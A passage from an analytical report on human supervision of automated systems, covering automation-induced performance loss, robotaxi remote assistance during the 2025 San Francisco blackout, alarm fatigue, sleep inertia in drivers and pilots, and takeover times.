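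A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment and correlated the degree of automation with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation of 0.51. In the nine experiments that tested how well people did the job themselves after the automation failed, more automation went with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased. Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree has further to fall.

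The losses looked worst where automation went from analysing a situation to choosing the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in that case, but the figure seems to rest on only two experiments. A plausible reason is that people who still have to choose each action must keep track of what is going on, whereas once the machine chooses, they can follow its work loosely or turn to something else.

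Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that these results apply to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, reported a result for taking over after a breakdown, and it showed no effect. They also had results from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator, where more automation had no detectable effect on routine performance or workload and improved situation awareness.

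The two researchers then made a fuller case in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), based on a simulator study in which expert operators performed realistic control tasks. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a team that included researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in the nuclear study but denied that the study had properly tested their claim, arguing that its simulation, measures and results could not support so strong a conclusion.

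The critics are right that an engineer can't use the meta-analysis to predict how a trained control-room crew will cope with a particular design. Its evidence on breakdowns comes almost entirely from students who had just learned a laboratory task. The nuclear studies' failure to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, though, since professional operators are hard to recruit in large numbers and modest effects are easy to miss in small samples. It is still unclear whether the degree of automation predicts how badly skilled operators will cope. The answer won't affect the separate finding that experts, too, check automated systems less when they are busy.

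### What drivers do when the car is steering

Because of partially automated cars, many people who never trained as supervisors now face this problem. The driver's hands and feet have little to do, a phone is within reach, and the car usually drives without needing help. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

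The clearest change was that drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things when the automation was on, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and there was no sign of publication bias. Drivers also glanced more at the instrument panel. Some of those glances may have been checks on the automation rather than neglect, though a driver reading the panel can still miss a stopped lorry.

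The evidence on other activities is less clear. Drivers did slightly more of them overall when the automation was on, mainly because of a large increase among three groups tested in simulators. The increase among the seven groups on real roads was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. Their category combined texting and holding a phone with talking to passengers, using the radio and following a navigation system, so the results don't show how much phone use alone increases.

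Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising an automated car and driving manually, so lower workload may not explain why drivers take up other activities while supervising. People felt the drive was less demanding with the automation on only in studies that gave them a second task in both conditions. If that holds outside experiments, automation seems to make the drive feel easier only when the driver is also doing something else, such as using a phone.

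Most of these studies can't show how people normally behave in their own cars. Researchers usually told participants when to use the automation, and people who know they are being observed may leave their phones alone. Vasta and Biondi found only one study that let drivers decide when to switch the system on. In that study, drivers' workload was lower with the automation on when they followed researchers' instructions, but the difference disappeared when drivers decided.

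Short experiments also miss what happens as drivers get used to the system. In one of the studies that Vasta and Biondi discuss, only drivers with experience of partial automation felt that it reduced their workload. Other researchers have suggested that growing experience makes drivers more complacent and more likely to take up distracting activities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, and researchers at MIT looked for such a change by lending cars to 20 volunteers for about a month and filming them as they drove. Half the volunteers had a Volvo that could keep its speed and stay in its lane. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn to something like a phone while the system was on. Ten drivers are too few to give a reliable figure for the public, but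 the change fits the laboratory account, in which drivers feel slightly less need to watch the road after each uneventful trip.

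## One person supervising many machines or alarms

When one person supervises several machines or patients, attending to one means neglecting the rest. This can happen to an operator directing a group of drones or a nurse answering alarms for several patients. Even a supervisor who is never bored or careless will keep some failures waiting, which leaves less time to respond to them.

### How many machines can one person run?

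Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run effectively at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so ten such robots take up all of it:

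fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10

This is optimistic because it assumes that each robot stops just as the person finishes with the one before, and that the person notices every stop immediately and never rests. It also treats the interaction time as fixed, which Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubted. With more robots, the person takes longer to choose which one to help and to work out what has been happening to it. Olsen and Goodrich thought that catching up on each robot's situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

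Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a stopped robot waits 30 seconds while the person finishes with another robot, and one more minute because the person hasn't noticed it stopped, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4.6 (9 ÷ 2.5 + 1).

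Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits by having 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. The operators had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

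The cut was 36% even with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users focused so much on improving the future schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. But unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in both the easy and the hard sessions.

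### Waiting in line

A machine that calls for help removes much of the delay in noticing, but its call may still have to wait its turn. Suppose calls reach one supervisor at random times and take three minutes each on average, some much less and some much more. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a call:

mean wait = average handling time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

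When calls rise from 10 to 18 an hour, the share of time the supervisor is busy rises from 50% to 90%, and the mean wait grows from 3 minutes to 27.

| Calls an hour | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 14 | 70% | 7 minutes | 26% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 80% |

Waits grow this fast because a supervisor cannot save idle time for later. Ten quiet minutes at the start of an hour do not help when four calls arrive together at the end. If every call took exactly three minutes, the mean waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. An employer who wants quick answers therefore has to pay supervisors to be idle for a good part of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, so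 supervisors may also make more mistakes when waits are long.

The table assumes a fleet so large that a few stopped machines do not affect the rate of new calls. Small fleets do better, because a machine that is already waiting cannot call again. Even so, delays can be substantial. Under the original fan-out formula, one person could supervise 20 machines that run for 57 minutes on average and then need three minutes of help. With random timing, each call would wait about nine minutes, and 16 or 17 machines would typically be running at any moment instead of 19.

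Sharing calls among supervisors greatly shortens waits. If ten supervisors take calls from a single line at 180 an hour, each is still busy 90% of the time, but the mean wait falls from 27 minutes to 2 because a call waits only when all ten are occupied.

That benefit depends on the machines failing independently, so that some run smoothly while others are in trouble. It disappears when a common cause makes many fail at once. Suppose a storm triples the calls to 540 an hour. Ten supervisors can together handle at most 200 an hour, so after an hour about 340 calls are waiting, and the next call will wait about an hour and 40 minutes. Average demand over a year is almost no help in judging whether the team can cope with such an hour.

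### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of one person supervising many machines. When a car needs guidance, it can send a request to a *remote assistant*, an employee who looks at the car's camera images and answers. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its assistants only give advice, and that a lorry must be able to stay safe if nobody answers. Tesla's assistants can also take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

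Waymo (2026), whose cars carry paying passengers in several US cities, reported a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time. That is about 43 cars per assistant, but the true ratio, which Waymo keeps confidential, is lower because some cars are always parked or charging. With 400,000 trips a week, each assistant covers an average of about 34 trips an hour. If every trip produced one half-minute question, the assistants would be busy 28% of the time, leaving plenty of slack on an ordinary day.

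The number of questions the cars send is unknown. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on their replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo wrote that the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves most questions itself before anyone replies.

The senator's report focused more on the delay in transmitting data, which averaged between about 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. That delay matters a lot for steering a car remotely, but it matters much less for answering a question than the queue, which can add minutes.

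One assistant can serve so many cars only because assistants do not watch them drive. Waymo's letter says that its staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle and are not expected to notice when a car needs help. Because they are not monitoring in the sense used here, they will not catch a mistake that a car's software makes with high confidence, and only the car's internal controls guard against such failures.

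An assistant who joins in the middle of a situation can also make mistakes. All the companies said that their cars would reject unsafe advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. This single case doesn't show how often assistants err, but it shows that the car's own checks can miss a wrong answer.

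### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The assistant is then a gate, in the sense used earlier, because the car waits for an answer.

The fullest company account is Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January 2026, which answered questions from California's utilities regulator. Traffic signals began failing around noon, and between then and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time. The cars operated without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about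 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the unanswered questions. For comparison, Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

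The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), described a March hearing on the outage. It reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo, so they had to wait when they needed a car moved.

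Each request was cautious and reasonable on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on, when its fleet was smaller, and a few requests at different times are easy to handle. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That description seems fair for the hour after 5 p.m., although the rule that made the cars request confirmation was part of their design.

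In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested how such a queue can add to its own delays. Some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. He also suspected, though he called this speculation, that the industry is poor at sorting requests when there are more than its staff can handle. If so, delays could be longer than the staff shortage alone would cause.

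Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. Reducing requests is probably better than hiring for the worst hour, because such a large team would be needed for only a few hours a year. But these measures address only one common cause. A flood or an earthquake would prompt different requests, and a mobile network failure could block the answers altogether.

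Another company, Zoox, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This works whatever the cause of the overload, as long as the company acts before a queue forms and the cars can get off the road without help.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to tell the city its ratio of assistants to cars or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Missy Cummings, who had co-written the correction for waiting times 17 years earlier, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Robotaxis blocked San Francisco streets again after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to a letter from the mayor reported by the local broadcaster KQED. Crowds and closed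 roads can strand cars even when assistants are free, so this jam may not have been the same failure.

### Alarms that need no answer

Most hospital alarms need no response, unlike a robotaxi's questions, which usually do. Monitors sound when a sensor slips or a reading briefly crosses a limit, and staff must decide each time whether to check. *Alarm fatigue* is the slowing or loss of response caused by hearing too many alarms that need no action.

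*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from earlier research. Between 85% and 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings were invalid, and intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two beds hears about 29 alarms an hour, and spending a minute checking each one would take almost half the shift. In a survey by a security company, computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

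Ignoring some of these alarms is sensible given the odds, but the alarm for a real emergency often sounds the same. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in an American children's hospital to see whether useless alarms slowed them down. About 87% of alarms about patients' condition needed no action in intensive care, and about 99% needed none on an ordinary ward. The more of these useless alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

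Alarm fatigue would produce this delay, but workload could too. A nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also have sicker patients and less time, and would then respond slowly even with complete trust in the monitors. The researchers acknowledged that they had not separated the two explanations. The delay is the same for the patient, but the remedies differ, because better alarms would not help much if the nurse has too many patients.

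Hospitals can remove a large share of alarms cheaply. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a heart ward at Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms by 89% without new equipment or extra staff, mainly by changing the default settings for heart rate and rhythm alarms. This is good evidence that a ward can be much quieter, but weaker evidence that patients are safer, because emergencies are so rare that it would take a long time on one ward to find out whether nurses were catching more of them.

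Process plants have gone further and set targets for the load on each operator. For steady operation, a widely used guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial companies, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The nurse with two of the noisiest beds would get alarms at nearly five times the first rate. For the ten minutes after a major upset, the guide rates fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as clearly excessive.

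Upsets have a separate target because alarms, like robotaxi problems, can share a cause. One failed pump can disturb the pressure, flow and temperature in everything connected to it, and each reading may set off its own alarm. A plant can meet its target for the average alarm rate for months and still overwhelm the operator with alarms during the ten most critical minutes. Engineers can group alarms that have a single cause or suppress those that follow from it, but they have to identify those alarms in advance.

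### Sending fewer alerts to a busy operator

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the flow of alerts to the person's workload. Their example is a submarine technician who would monitor the security of nearly a thousand networked devices alongside other duties. An AI system would examine each alert, write out its reasoning and estimate the risk. It would then handle the alert alone, ask the technician to check one step, ask for a full review or pass the case to experts ashore, depending on the risk and how busy the technician is likely to be.

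The system would estimate the technician's workload from data that the submarine already records, so nobody would have to wear sensors. For instance, more than 15 nearby vessels, or three or more changes of course, speed or depth in an hour, would count as high load. When the load is high, the system would withhold low-value alerts from the technician. It would also use the submarine's outside communications to estimate how exposed the submarine is to attack, and this separate estimate would make it readier to pass alerts on.

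This design sensibly reduces the number of calls entering the queue when each one takes longer to handle, but it has not been tested. Its central claim is that a vessel's circumstances predict how well its crew can review alerts. Conklin and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis and say the thresholds still need to be calibrated against real records.

The design also moves the risk of a miss from the tired technician to the software that ranks the alerts. If the software wrongly rates a real attack as trivial during a busy hour, the technician will never see it. The proposal would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly send the technician some alerts that the system could have handled alone. An audit would find the mistake too late to stop that attack, though it may prevent the next one. Olsen and Goodrich anticipated this problem in a simpler system, a display that shows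 a security guard whichever cameras detect the most movement. In a windstorm, the display would keep showing moving trees.

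## Supervisors who are asleep or newly woken

A sleeping supervisor does no monitoring. Some sleep against the rules, like a ship's officer who nods off alone on the bridge or a driver who dozes in a partially automated car. Other systems are designed to let the supervisor sleep. People with diabetes go to bed wearing blood sugar monitors that sound an alarm if the level goes too high or too low. A Level 4 car could let its driver nap until the car nears the edge of its service area, and Europe's aviation regulator has studied whether one airline pilot could sleep while the other flies.

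When the design allows sleep, an alarm has to do the looking and noticing. The chance of a rescue is again a product:

P(rescue) = P(alarm sounds in time) × P(person wakes, if it sounds) × P(person acts correctly in time, if awake)

The first factor excludes every failure that the machine can't detect. It is probably lowest for people who sleep against the rules, because the designers assumed somebody would be watching and may not have provided alarms for the failures that person was there to catch.

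### Waking to an alarm

Buckingham and colleagues reported in 2005 on how 20 people aged 4 to 17 with type 1 diabetes responded to glucose alarms at night. Each spent about a day in a research centre wearing two glucose monitors, and an infrared camera filmed them from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The monitors sounded 240 alarms, three-quarters of them while the wearer was asleep.

The wearers woke to 29% of the alarms. Because a single change in blood sugar could set off several alarms, the researchers also grouped them into events at least half an hour apart, and the wearers woke during 66% of those. Repetition alone could explain the difference. If each alarm independently had a 29% chance of waking someone, three in a row would have a 64% chance. But a child who sleeps through one alarm is probably more likely than average to sleep through the next, and every repeat uses up some of the time budget.

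Children aged 4 to 6 responded to 17% of alarms, those aged 7 to 11 to 20%, and adolescents to 53%. Parents, who would be the backup for a small child, responded to 37%. About a third of the alarms were inaudible on the recording, so some sleepers may have had very little sound to wake them.

The most reassuring result is that the young person woke in each of the 11 events where blood tests confirmed low blood sugar. But 11 events are too few to establish that the alarms are safe to rely on. If the true chance of sleeping through such an event were 24%, waking in all 11 would still happen about one time in 20.

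More than half of the events (55%) were false alarms, meaning a blood test confirmed neither high nor low sugar. The wearers woke to 40% of the first alarms of the night but only 28% of the later ones. Alarm fatigue or tiredness after a broken night could explain the drop. Depth of sleep is a less likely explanation, because people usually sleep most deeply in the first part of the night.

Later research suggests that the interruptions are still a burden. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a 2025 review of glucose monitoring in children and teenagers, describes parents who wake many times a night to give insulin or sugar. In research it cites, about 70% of parents and carers rated their sleep as fairly bad or very bad. According to the review, it is reasonable for tired families to become less willing to respond, although low blood sugar at night needs a quick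 response.

A device that can act by itself makes a missed alarm less dangerous. In *Adolescents’ and their parents’ experiences of using a closed-loop system*, an interview study of families with automated insulin delivery, a 14-year-old said she had sometimes slept through the alarm until it grew louder. Her device stops giving insulin when her blood sugar is low, even if she stays asleep, so the alarm has more time to wake her.

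### The first minutes awake

A newly woken supervisor may be unable to help because of sleep inertia, a state in which the brain keeps some of the slow electrical activity of sleep and people think slowly and feel disoriented. Estimates of how long it lasts depend heavily on the test. *Resync* (Colley, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that range from one minute to four hours, with the worst effects generally in the first 20 minutes.

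Sleep researchers divide sleep without rapid eye movements into light, stable and deep stages. Sleep inertia is usually worst after deep sleep, less severe after stable sleep and mildest after light sleep, according to *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025). Earlier sleep loss and the time of day also affect it, and people do worse when something wakes them than when they wake naturally. This tends to put supervisors woken by an alarm at a disadvantage, and at night they are often already short of sleep.

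Sleep inertia reduces speed more than accuracy, whereas going without sleep reduces accuracy more than speed. A slow, correct response is often good enough, but when little time is available it can fail as completely as a wrong one.

Tomzig's team also tested whether an emergency shocks people into alertness. They asked 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then had them sleep in a simulated automated car with a reclining seat. A warning gave them 30 seconds to take over. After waking from stable or deep sleep, the volunteers still had more slow brain activity than when awake beforehand, but their hearts beat faster. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the faster heartbeat reflected the stress of having to act while groggy. If so, a newly woken supervisor can be frightened and highly motivated but unable to think clearly.

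Airlines manage sleep inertia mainly by having pilots wait before they resume duty. Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap on board. Passengers were injured in the incident that followed, and the incident report identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

Little evidence supports quicker remedies. Caffeine takes too long to work when a supervisor has to act at once. Colley's team tried to wake 45 people in virtual-reality headsets with either a sound or a gradually brightening light, and found no difference in how well they did simple mental tasks afterward. Only 14 of the 45 had fallen asleep, so the experiment was a weak test of either method.

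### Taking over a car after a nap

Driving shows the effects of sleep inertia clearly because steering errors are easy to measure from second to second. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, tested 31 people in a realistic driving simulator, once when they were alert and once after brain recordings had confirmed stable sleep. The drivers took control 15 seconds after waking and made more errors than they had when alert. They were very poor at staying in lane for the first three minutes, then recovered rapidly. They also drove more slowly than usual, and their speed was still less steady than normal at the end of the ten-minute measurement period.

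Newly woken drivers slow down, which is a sensible response to feeling groggy. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues found that sleepy drivers who had not napped kept up their speed, and their lane-keeping did not recover over a ten-minute drive. A nap may therefore be safer on balance than hours of drowsy driving, provided that nobody needs the driver in the first few minutes after waking.

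Colley's team summarise earlier experiments by Wörle, in which people reacted about three seconds more slowly after sleep but could take over adequately with 60 seconds' warning. A three-second delay would use up most of the 3.9 seconds that the driver in the opening example had to respond to the stationary lorry, and that driver was awake and already watching the road.

In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) set no deadline. Nine people made a total of 33 simulated drives. After a nap, they took an average of a minute and a half from the alarm to switch off the automation, and at most about three and a half minutes. A 2026 heise online report on research at the same German institute, *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, says that a driver who is only resting with closed eyes is ready in about ten seconds, while a sleeping driver needs at least two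 minutes.

The minute and a half is longer than the minimum, because people who are in no hurry take more time than they need. But it covers only the time until the driver took control, and Wörle's drivers still wandered in their lane for minutes afterward. A designer who counts drivers as available as soon as they press the button will overestimate what they can do.

At 120 km/h a car travels 3 kilometres in a minute and a half and 7 kilometres in three and a half minutes. A car with a good map can easily give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a mattress that falls off the van in front. If the driver is allowed to sleep, the car has to deal with sudden problems itself and have somewhere safe to stop if the driver doesn't wake. The simulated car in Tomzig's experiment came to a standstill when the 30 seconds ran out.

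Pilots who nap in flight limit themselves to 40 minutes to avoid deep sleep and the grogginess that can follow, a practice that comes from NASA research. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, tested nap limits on the 24 simulator drivers, waking them after 20, 40 or 60 minutes. Longer naps led to slower takeovers. Drivers made more errors after waking from stable or deep sleep, but the length of the nap did not affect the number of errors. The researchers concluded that a car should estimate its driver's stage of sleep rather than rely on a time limit.

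That conclusion may be too pessimistic for drivers who are well rested. The volunteers had slept for about four hours the night before, and short naps are more likely to cause inertia in sleep-deprived people. Rested people whom Hirsch and colleagues woke from an afternoon nap of 15 to 20 minutes drove no worse than people who had not napped. But drivers who choose to nap in a car will often be tired, so the results from sleep-deprived volunteers are probably the better guide for safety planning.

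### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Long flights usually carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting while two remain at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other rested or slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a three-year study of the idea, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

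Under the proposal, the two pilots face different problems as supervisors. The pilot at the controls watches a highly automated aircraft for hours with nobody to talk to or to notice a mistake. The other pilot is asleep but serves as the backup in an emergency, including one in which the first pilot collapses.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of five professional crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at three in the morning, and at half past six the first officer put on a sleeping mask while the captain flew. For three of the crews, the destination airport closed unexpectedly 67 minutes later, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after that. The other two crews had the same fire about 40 minutes after their rest period ended as planned.

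The crews with a newly woken pilot completed the measured emergency actions as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his captain had to work harder to do both jobs. The timings therefore show that a crew can cope with one groggy member when the other is alert. They are much weaker evidence of how a groggy pilot would manage alone if the captain were ill. The crews also had three minutes between the airport closure and the fire, and a sudden failure might leave less time.

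Five crews are enough to detect only a very large difference in speed. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but struggled to recruit pilots. Results for the pilot who stayed awake were less encouraging, since fatigue and boredom were higher during the solo period than before or after it. A longer solo period would give the other pilot more time to sleep and to recover from sleeping, but would leave the first pilot alone for longer.

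EASA's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (mid-2025) concluded that a level of safety equivalent to normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main reasons as pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots, none of which today's cockpits could adequately offset. Sleep inertia is therefore only part of the case against the proposal, because a sleeping pilot cannot cross-check anything, however quickly they become alert on waking.

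IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, doubts that the new risks can ever be reduced to a tolerable level and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. Manufacturers, by contrast, treat the obstacle as technological. EASA's finding concerned current flight decks, and *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research despite the agency's pause. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

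Both sides have something to gain, since the federation represents pilots whose jobs are at stake and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell. The study found that nobody could show resting in this way to be as safe as the present arrangement, but it did not find that it would cause accidents. Because two-pilot flying is already very safe, it seems right that those who want to change it should produce the evidence.

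### Sleep that nobody planned

Supervising a machine can itself make people fall asleep. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, had 59 people complete two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one driving by hand and the other keeping their hands on the wheel while the car drove itself. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which occur as a person drifts towards sleep.

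In the first group, these averaged 14 per drive when people were supervising and 5 when they were driving. A second group averaged 7 when supervising and fewer than 1 when driving. A third group, who listened to music of their choice, averaged 6 and fewer than 1. Music did not remove the difference, but it seemed to prevent the slower reactions that the other groups showed after supervising.

The volunteers had kept to their usual six or so hours of sleep a night. They were equally short of sleep on both drives, so steering had apparently been limiting their sleepiness. Many commuters sleep no more than six hours, so the result is more relevant to ordinary driving than experiments on people who have been up most of the night.

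Drivers may also fall asleep when the rules require them to remain available. Wörle and Metz's *Misuse or abuse of automation* reports that half the participants slept during a simulator study of a Level 3 car. The proportion would presumably be lower on a real road, where a crash could kill them, but designers who rely on a quick takeover can't assume that no driver will be asleep.

On 22 May 2025 the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore near Trondheim, Norway, at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. None of the 16 crew was hurt. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch and was charged with negligent navigation.

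According to a CBS News report on the grounding, the ship should have changed course as it entered the fjord but carried straight on. Early reports described no fault in the steering. An alarm that sounds only when equipment breaks down would not have helped, because a person had failed to make a planned turn. At 16 knots a ship covers about 500 metres a minute, so it travels about 5 kilometres on its last course during a ten-minute nap.

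The ship had an alarm meant to check that the officer was awake. The Norwegian Maritime Authority inspected the ship after it was refloated and confirmed that this alarm had been off before the grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). That supports the officer's claim that no alarm sounded. Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off* adds that an official thought the accident could have been avoided if the alarm had been on, and that inspectors found shortcomings in the ship's safety management. Responsibility may therefore extend beyond the officer who fell asleep.

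The evidence of drivers sleeping while supervising automated cars is mostly video. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter from a member of Congress citing 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Tesla says that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving both require fully attentive drivers. If the sleepers were not pretending, the videos show that the cars' safeguards do not always keep drivers awake, but they cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

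Most such naps will end without harm, which makes them easy to repeat. In the earlier example of a car that fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, a driver who sleeps for ten minutes has about a one-in-6,000 chance of a failure beginning during the nap. A million such naps would include roughly 170 failures. In a car without automation, a driver who falls asleep usually drifts out of the lane within seconds, so people have much less opportunity to conclude that sleeping is safe.

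Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones into closed lanes of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The crash seriously injured two officers inside, and two others ran clear. The 22-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol that he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

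Reports differ on whether the system was on. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* notes that CBS Sacramento first reported that investigators had not determined this, and two days later that they described the car as being in self-driving mode. NBC Bay Area reported that it was still unknown. If the system was on, the car failed to respond properly to a closed road and nobody was watching to correct it. If it was off, the driver fell asleep in an ordinary car crash, and his account of the automation was wrong.

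Evidence suggested that the brakes came on one to two seconds before the impact, though it is unclear whether the driver or the car applied them. A car travelling at 105 km/h (65 mph) takes about 3.6 seconds to stop under hard braking. Even if the driver had woken when the brakes came on, with no sleep inertia, he could not have stopped in time.

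## How much time a person needs to step in

Even a wide-awake driver needs time to put down a phone, look up and work out what is wrong. Designers of cars, reactors and airliners all have to assume a length for this delay, and their assumptions range from a few seconds to half an hour.

### Takeover times in cars

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They supplied 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds.

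Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. Much of the delay therefore probably comes from putting the device down and moving the arms back to the wheel. People also responded a second faster on their second takeover. Many experiments test the same person repeatedly, so their averages will be too low for a driver whose first takeover is a real emergency.

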